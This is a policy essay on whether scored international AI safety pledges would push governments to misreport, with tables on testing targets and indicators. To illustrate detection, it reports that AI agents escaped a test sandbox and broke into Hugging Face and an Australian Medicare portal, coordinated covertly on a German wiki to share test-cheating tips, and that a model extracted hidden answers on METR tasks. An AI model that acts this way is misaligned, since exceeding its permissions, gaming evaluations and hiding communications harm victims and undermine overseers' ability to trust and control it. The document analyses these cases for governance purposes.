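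Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said before leaving for China that the two sides would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi Jinping met there on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

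If Bessent's account is right, this is a pledge by two states, but it has no published text, reporting date or measure of success. The incident channel is closer to a reporting duty, but the warnings pass between two governments, so outsiders would not know whether a year without warnings meant that there had been no incidents or that one side had failed to report them.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires its parties to report periodically on what they have done to apply it. It focuses more on human rights, democracy and the rule of law than on the dangers of frontier models, and it does not rank or grade the parties.

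Several indices already rank countries on AI. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, ranks governments on how ready they are to use AI in public services. The Global Index on Responsible AI compares national policies, with an emphasis on human rights. Neither index tests whether a state has kept a promise about the safety of advanced models. Such rankings draw much of their evidence from governments' own laws and strategies, so a government can improve its position by publishing a new strategy.

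In 2023 Robert Trager, who now sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel, and several colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, for how well they oversee AI. States could then refuse imports whose production had involved AI from uncertified countries, so a government would have a great deal to gain from a good assessment. Unlike pledge-and-review, the scheme would require every country to meet common standards instead of choosing its own.

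Neither model currently has much support from the US government. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he has also said it needs watching.

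## Would scored AI safety pledges lead governments to misreport?

The argument that scored AI safety pledges would lead governments to report false figures has four premises:

1. The score rests on figures that the scored state supplies.
2. The score matters to the people who report those figures.
3. Outsiders are unlikely to discover a false figure.
4. The state has no easier escape, such as a weak pledge or a convenient definition.

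Falsification is likely only where all four conditions hold. The fourth is mostly unmet at present, because a government that chooses its own pledge and defines its terms seldom needs to make up figures. That could change if a treaty fixed the definitions before anyone could check the figures.

### Whose figures would the score use?

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, shows how an agreement can come to depend on self-reports. Each state would report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced computer hardware. The reporting procedure must allow for verification, including the detection of secret sites, but states promise only to negotiate in good faith about letting independent evaluators investigate inside their borders. A treaty with this wording would therefore rely on declared figures at first, and inspections might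 never follow.

A scorer could try to do without the state's figures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes audits of any model whose development uses more than a set amount of computing power, with an international network of AI safety institutes overseeing them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical tools for verification do not work yet, but argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace them. Anyone can also read a country's laws or list the models its companies have released.

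This objection would succeed if states let the inspectors in, but Scher and Thiergart say that would take significant political will. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, says that the field has yet to examine many questions of implementation in any detail. Scores are much easier to set up than inspections, so they would probably come first. An audit by another country's safety institute would be an independent measure, but an institute can be part of the government under review, as Australia's is, and its audit would then be another self-report.

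In AI, though, the original figures would mostly come from companies rather than the state. Companies train the models, arrange most of the tests and are usually the first to know when something goes wrong. A national body would collect their figures and pass them to the treaty body. A false national figure could therefore start in a company, as false Chinese growth figures start in counties, and the government could report it in good faith.

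### Would anyone lie for a grade?

Governments may not find it worthwhile to lie for a better grade if the grade carries no money or penalty. In the simple model of the reporter's choice, cutting the reward from 50 to 2 while keeping k at 4 lowers the largest lie worth telling from 5 units to 1.

States that dislike an agreement can also stay out of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A year later, more than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that did not grade them. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out that Donald Trump has twice pulled the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, which many people would like to use as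 a model for an AI agreement. It also suggests that states may hesitate to punish others for missed commitments for fear of drawing attention to their own.

The officials who fill in the forms may care more than their country does about how the record looks. In September 2026, while Australian officials were dealing with an AI agent's break-in at a government website, a representative of the responsible minister suggested informing the national AI Safety Institute early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The remark shows that an official can worry about how a record will look even when no score depends on it. But it is only weak evidence of a motive to misreport, since expecting awkward questions pushed the official towards telling the institute.

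Rivalry could give governments a much stronger motive to misreport than the prospect of a good score. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states may be unwilling to limit their AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Suppose two rivals both pledge to test every model before release, and each test takes three months. A state that skips the tests but reports having done them gains three months on a rival that believes the report. Governments would face the same temptation under a treaty without scores, so scoring would not be the main cause of the misreporting.

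Some proposals would attach consequences to AI safety pledges. In *What AI Governance Demands*, published in July 2026, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio calls for a framework of "verification-based trust" (Palacio 2026). The full text, reprinted in Pearls and Irritations as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, combines voluntary commitments on the Paris model with political bodies "capable of imposing consequences when commitments are ignored". Consequences would make governments take the pledges seriously, but would also give them more reason to misreport. Palacio's plan includes independent testing, which would have to start at the same time as the consequences.

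### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Two incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's models show how differently problems can be discovered. They also show how hard such events are to detect. Because neither incident involved a state's report and OpenAI had no target to meet, they provide little evidence about anyone's willingness to lie.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models were running as agents, able to use software tools and take many steps without a person directing them. From 8 July some of them escaped the isolated test environment onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

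The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about unusual activity. On 20 July it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

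Here the victim's records worked as an independent measure. If OpenAI had wanted to hide the attack, it would have had to rely on Hugging Face never following up on the server address.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about one of the tests, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others. If a regulator had asked OpenAI's leaders on 15 July how many outside companies their agents had broken into that month, they could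 have honestly but wrongly answered "none".

### Ninety-two days in Australia

In the Australian case, the victim did not notice the breach. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

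Information Age describes emails and text messages, released by the Australian government in November, that show how the news passed from office to office.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past tests and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
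| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it |

Suppose Australia had owed a treaty body a count of such incidents. A report of zero on 1 August would have been wrong, though apparently nobody knew it. By 1 September OpenAI knew, but the government could still have reported zero in good faith. On 17 September Services Australia knew too, but the AI Safety Institute did not, so an institute compiling the report could honestly have left the breach out. The institute learned of the breach after 92 days, and for up to 54 of those days OpenAI had no record of it.

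To prove falsification, an international judge would have to establish what each of these offices knew when the government submitted its report. A government that preferred not to know could make this harder by assigning the reporting to an office that hears about incidents last.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach of an Australian health department website "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The government's own inquiry will examine why its security agencies missed the intrusion, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). This supports the premise that false figures are hard to catch. If a government can miss a break-in at its own website, a treaty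 body abroad has little chance of detecting one that the government leaves out of its report.

But secrets of this kind also get out in other ways. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board to share tips on cheating in tests. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by the agents, and that OpenAI employees spoke anonymously to Reuters. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had published it. The Australian government released almost 100 pages of its own correspondence because a senator asked for them. A government that hid an incident would have to worry that victims, researchers, journalists or staff would reveal it, at least in a country where staff and journalists can speak safely.

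All these incidents left traces outside the company, such as odd edits on a wiki or passwords that another company had to replace. Inventing a safety test leaves no such traces, so a company that does it is considerably less likely to be caught than one that hides an attack, until the untested model does some harm.

### When the evidence is secret

An international checker would want to see the test results, but companies have good reasons not to share them. A description of how testers got around a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same, and other results would be useful to competitors.

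Outside testers already work under these limits. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI also set the terms when it invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine the Hugging Face attack. The researchers reviewed about a week of events and had only a few days in OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access and want to keep it.

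Governments also have their own reasons for secrecy. Palacio points out that AI is increasingly central to military targeting, cyber operations and intelligence analysis. A government could therefore tell a treaty body that it has tested a model but cannot release the results. It could say that the results belong to the company, and the company could say that the government has classified them. Both might be telling the truth, but the checker could not tell this case from one in which no test took place, so secrecy lowers k in the model.

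A scorer can give no credit for anything it cannot see, as Wang and colleagues did when they scored companies. This rule removes the gain from claiming a secret test that never happened. But it also gives a state that tests its models thoroughly but secretly the same mark as a state that does nothing, and it encourages governments to publish details that would be safer unpublished.

The bodies that judge compliance can also withhold information. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki, but would not say when. If the wiki episode counts as a serious incident, outsiders need that date to tell whether OpenAI met the EU's reporting deadline.

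### Seventeen tests out of twenty

Suppose a government pledges that 95 percent of its companies' frontier models will undergo a safety test before release. It expects 20 releases this year. By November, testers have examined 17 of the 20 models, or 85 percent, and the other three are due out in December.

| What the government does | Models tested | Models counted | Figure reported | True under the rules? |
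|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the shortfall | 17 | 20 | 85% | Yes |
| Has two more models tested | 19 | 20 | 95% | Yes |
| Redefines "frontier" to drop the three untested models | 17 | 17 | 100% | Yes, if it publishes the change |
| Invents two tests | 17 | 20 | 95% | No |

The new definition produces the best score of the four without making anyone safer. It has to exclude all three untested models, because excluding one gives 89 percent and excluding two gives 94. If "frontier" means any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the untested models are the three smallest, the government can exclude them just by raising that threshold.

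Inventing the tests gives a lower score and needs accomplices, because the companies and the testing body's staff know whether anyone tested the models. If one of the models later helps someone carry out an attack, investigators will ask for the test report. In the simple model, with the gap measured in percentage points, a reward of 50 and a k of 4, a lie of 10 points carries an expected punishment of 200. Even if secrecy cut k to 1, the lie would only break even. A published change of definition, by contrast, risks some bad press.

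The government could also have pledged 85 percent from the start. *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* predicts that states will promise too little if they foresee no consequences. Similarly, *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018) uses a theoretical model of negotiations like those in Paris and finds that the pledges states settle on are collectively inefficient.

A pledge to test models "before release" also leaves out models that are never released. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it did the damage during a test. A country could have tested every model its companies released that month and truthfully reported 100 percent, even though the attack originated there.

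Even when everyone agrees on the definition, somebody has to decide how to count. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

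| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, the standard method | about 11.3 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Counted it as success | more than 270 hours |

METR published all of the figures but did not consider any of them robust. The highest is at least 23 times the lowest, even though nobody altered a test result.

Suppose a pledge required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. A government that could choose the counting rule after seeing these results could put GPT-5.6 Sol above or below that threshold. If the pledge had specified METR's standard method in advance, the estimate would fall below the threshold, but its 95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 40 hours, extends well above it.

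Treaty drafters can close many of these gaps. Palacio's proposal includes common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny and shared standards for evaluation. A treaty could also make each government list in January the models it expects to count, before anyone knows which of them will go untested. But AI changes quickly, and a counting rule from a few years ago might not have covered a model that cheats. Someone would have to revise the definitions regularly, as Palacio also proposes, and each revision would give governments a chance to argue for definitions that suit them.

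Once the gaps in the definition are closed, the government that has tested 17 models can also no longer reclassify its way out of a shortfall. It can test two more, admit that it missed the target, or lie. If every qualified tester is busy until January, it cannot reach 95 percent by testing, and falsification, previously the worst of several ways to report success, becomes the only one. A treaty that tightens its definitions should therefore improve its checks at the same time, or governments that would have reclassified models may falsify their reports instead.

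A 95 percent testing target would be harder for countries that release few models. A country that releases 20 can leave one untested and still meet the target, but a country that releases ten has to test them all, because nine out of ten is only 90 percent. If one of its tests were late, it would miss the target, and it could hide the miss by inventing a single test.

### Which AI figures are most exposed?

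A score could use many indicators besides completed tests, and governments could falsify some of them much more easily than others.

| Indicator | Which figure looks good | Easiest way to improve it without improving safety | What outsiders can check | Risk of falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests completed | High | Run quick tests or count fewer models | The list of released models, but seldom the tests | Moderate |
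| Incidents reported | Low | Search less or call incidents minor | Incidents that a victim or researcher notices | High |
| Money spent | High | Relabel existing spending | Published budgets and audits | Low |
| Laws passed | High | Pass a weak law | The whole text | Very low |

A count of incidents is the measure most open to misreporting because officials can improve it by leaving incidents out. They probably find omission easier than making a false statement, as the Queensland experiment suggested. An official who omits an incident can also say later that it seemed too minor to include, which is hard to disprove.

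Counting reported incidents also penalises those who search hardest for them. By October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search its old records for more, according to Information Age. A company that did not search would have had fewer to report. Anthropic told the same Australian inquiry that it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, and added, "we have looked". A report of no incidents is stronger evidence that none occurred if it follows a search, so a score would need to record how thorough the search was as well as what it found.

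METR treats some reported misbehaviour as reassuring. It reasoned that since OpenAI had caught and shared GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious cheating, OpenAI would probably catch more dangerous tendencies as well. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. A scorer that gave its best marks to the lowest counts of reported misbehaviour would reward a result that METR might find alarming.

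Spending is harder to invent, because budgets pass through parliaments and auditors, but a government can easily relabel it. If it reclassifies a $200 million programme for protecting hospital computers as AI safety, its safety budget rises by $200 million without any new work. Companies' figures have the same weakness. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power now goes towards improving alignment, meaning whether models do what people intend. An outsider would need to know which work OpenAI counts as alignment before comparing the figure with another company's.

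Laws are the hardest indicator to falsify, since a scorer can check whether a statute exists. But the number of laws is a poor measure of how safe people are. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the one on the German wiki. A country could score well for having such laws even if they don't cover the incidents that worry people most.

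Laws and budgets are easy to verify but only loosely related to safety. Tests and incidents are more informative about safety, but to use them a scorer has to rely on records that companies and governments control.

### The case for scoring anyway

Without a score, governments may ignore their pledges. Companies' record of voluntary disclosure is not encouraging. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says that the company refused to answer, and the wiki episode became public later through the press.

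Public attention then seems to have had some effect. OpenAI announced that it would develop a framework for disclosing such incidents. By 18 September, according to news reports, it had disclosed six new ones and promised to publish those that were ready within six business days. In October, both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. These events show how companies responded to a scandal, so they are weaker evidence of how governments would respond to scoring. But a regular score would at least prompt the same questions every year, including in years without a scandal.

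Scored pledges may also be worthwhile even if they lead to some false reporting. For example, a government might test 10 of its 20 frontier models under an unscored pledge, but test 17 and falsely claim 19 under a scored one. Seven more models would be tested, although the published figure would be too high by two. English hospitals treated emergency patients faster under waiting-time targets, even though some of the gains came from gaming. Scoring is not guaranteed to increase testing, however, since Barrett and Dannenberg found that review raised promises more reliably than contributions.

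The harm done by the two invented tests depends on who uses the figure. If campaigners use it to embarrass a minister, the minister faces less criticism than he or she should, and little else happens. If a rival government is deciding whether to delay its own models, it may delay them in return for tests that never took place. It may also discover the lie and abandon the agreement. Scores therefore seem a reasonable risk when they serve mainly to put pressure on governments, but a much worse one when other states base their own restraint on them.

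A false figure in a public report can also be useful evidence later. Nobody can show that a government lied about how many models it tested if it never gave a number. But if it claimed 19 out of 20 and published each model's name and test date, an employee of one of the companies can tell if the entry for her own model is false.
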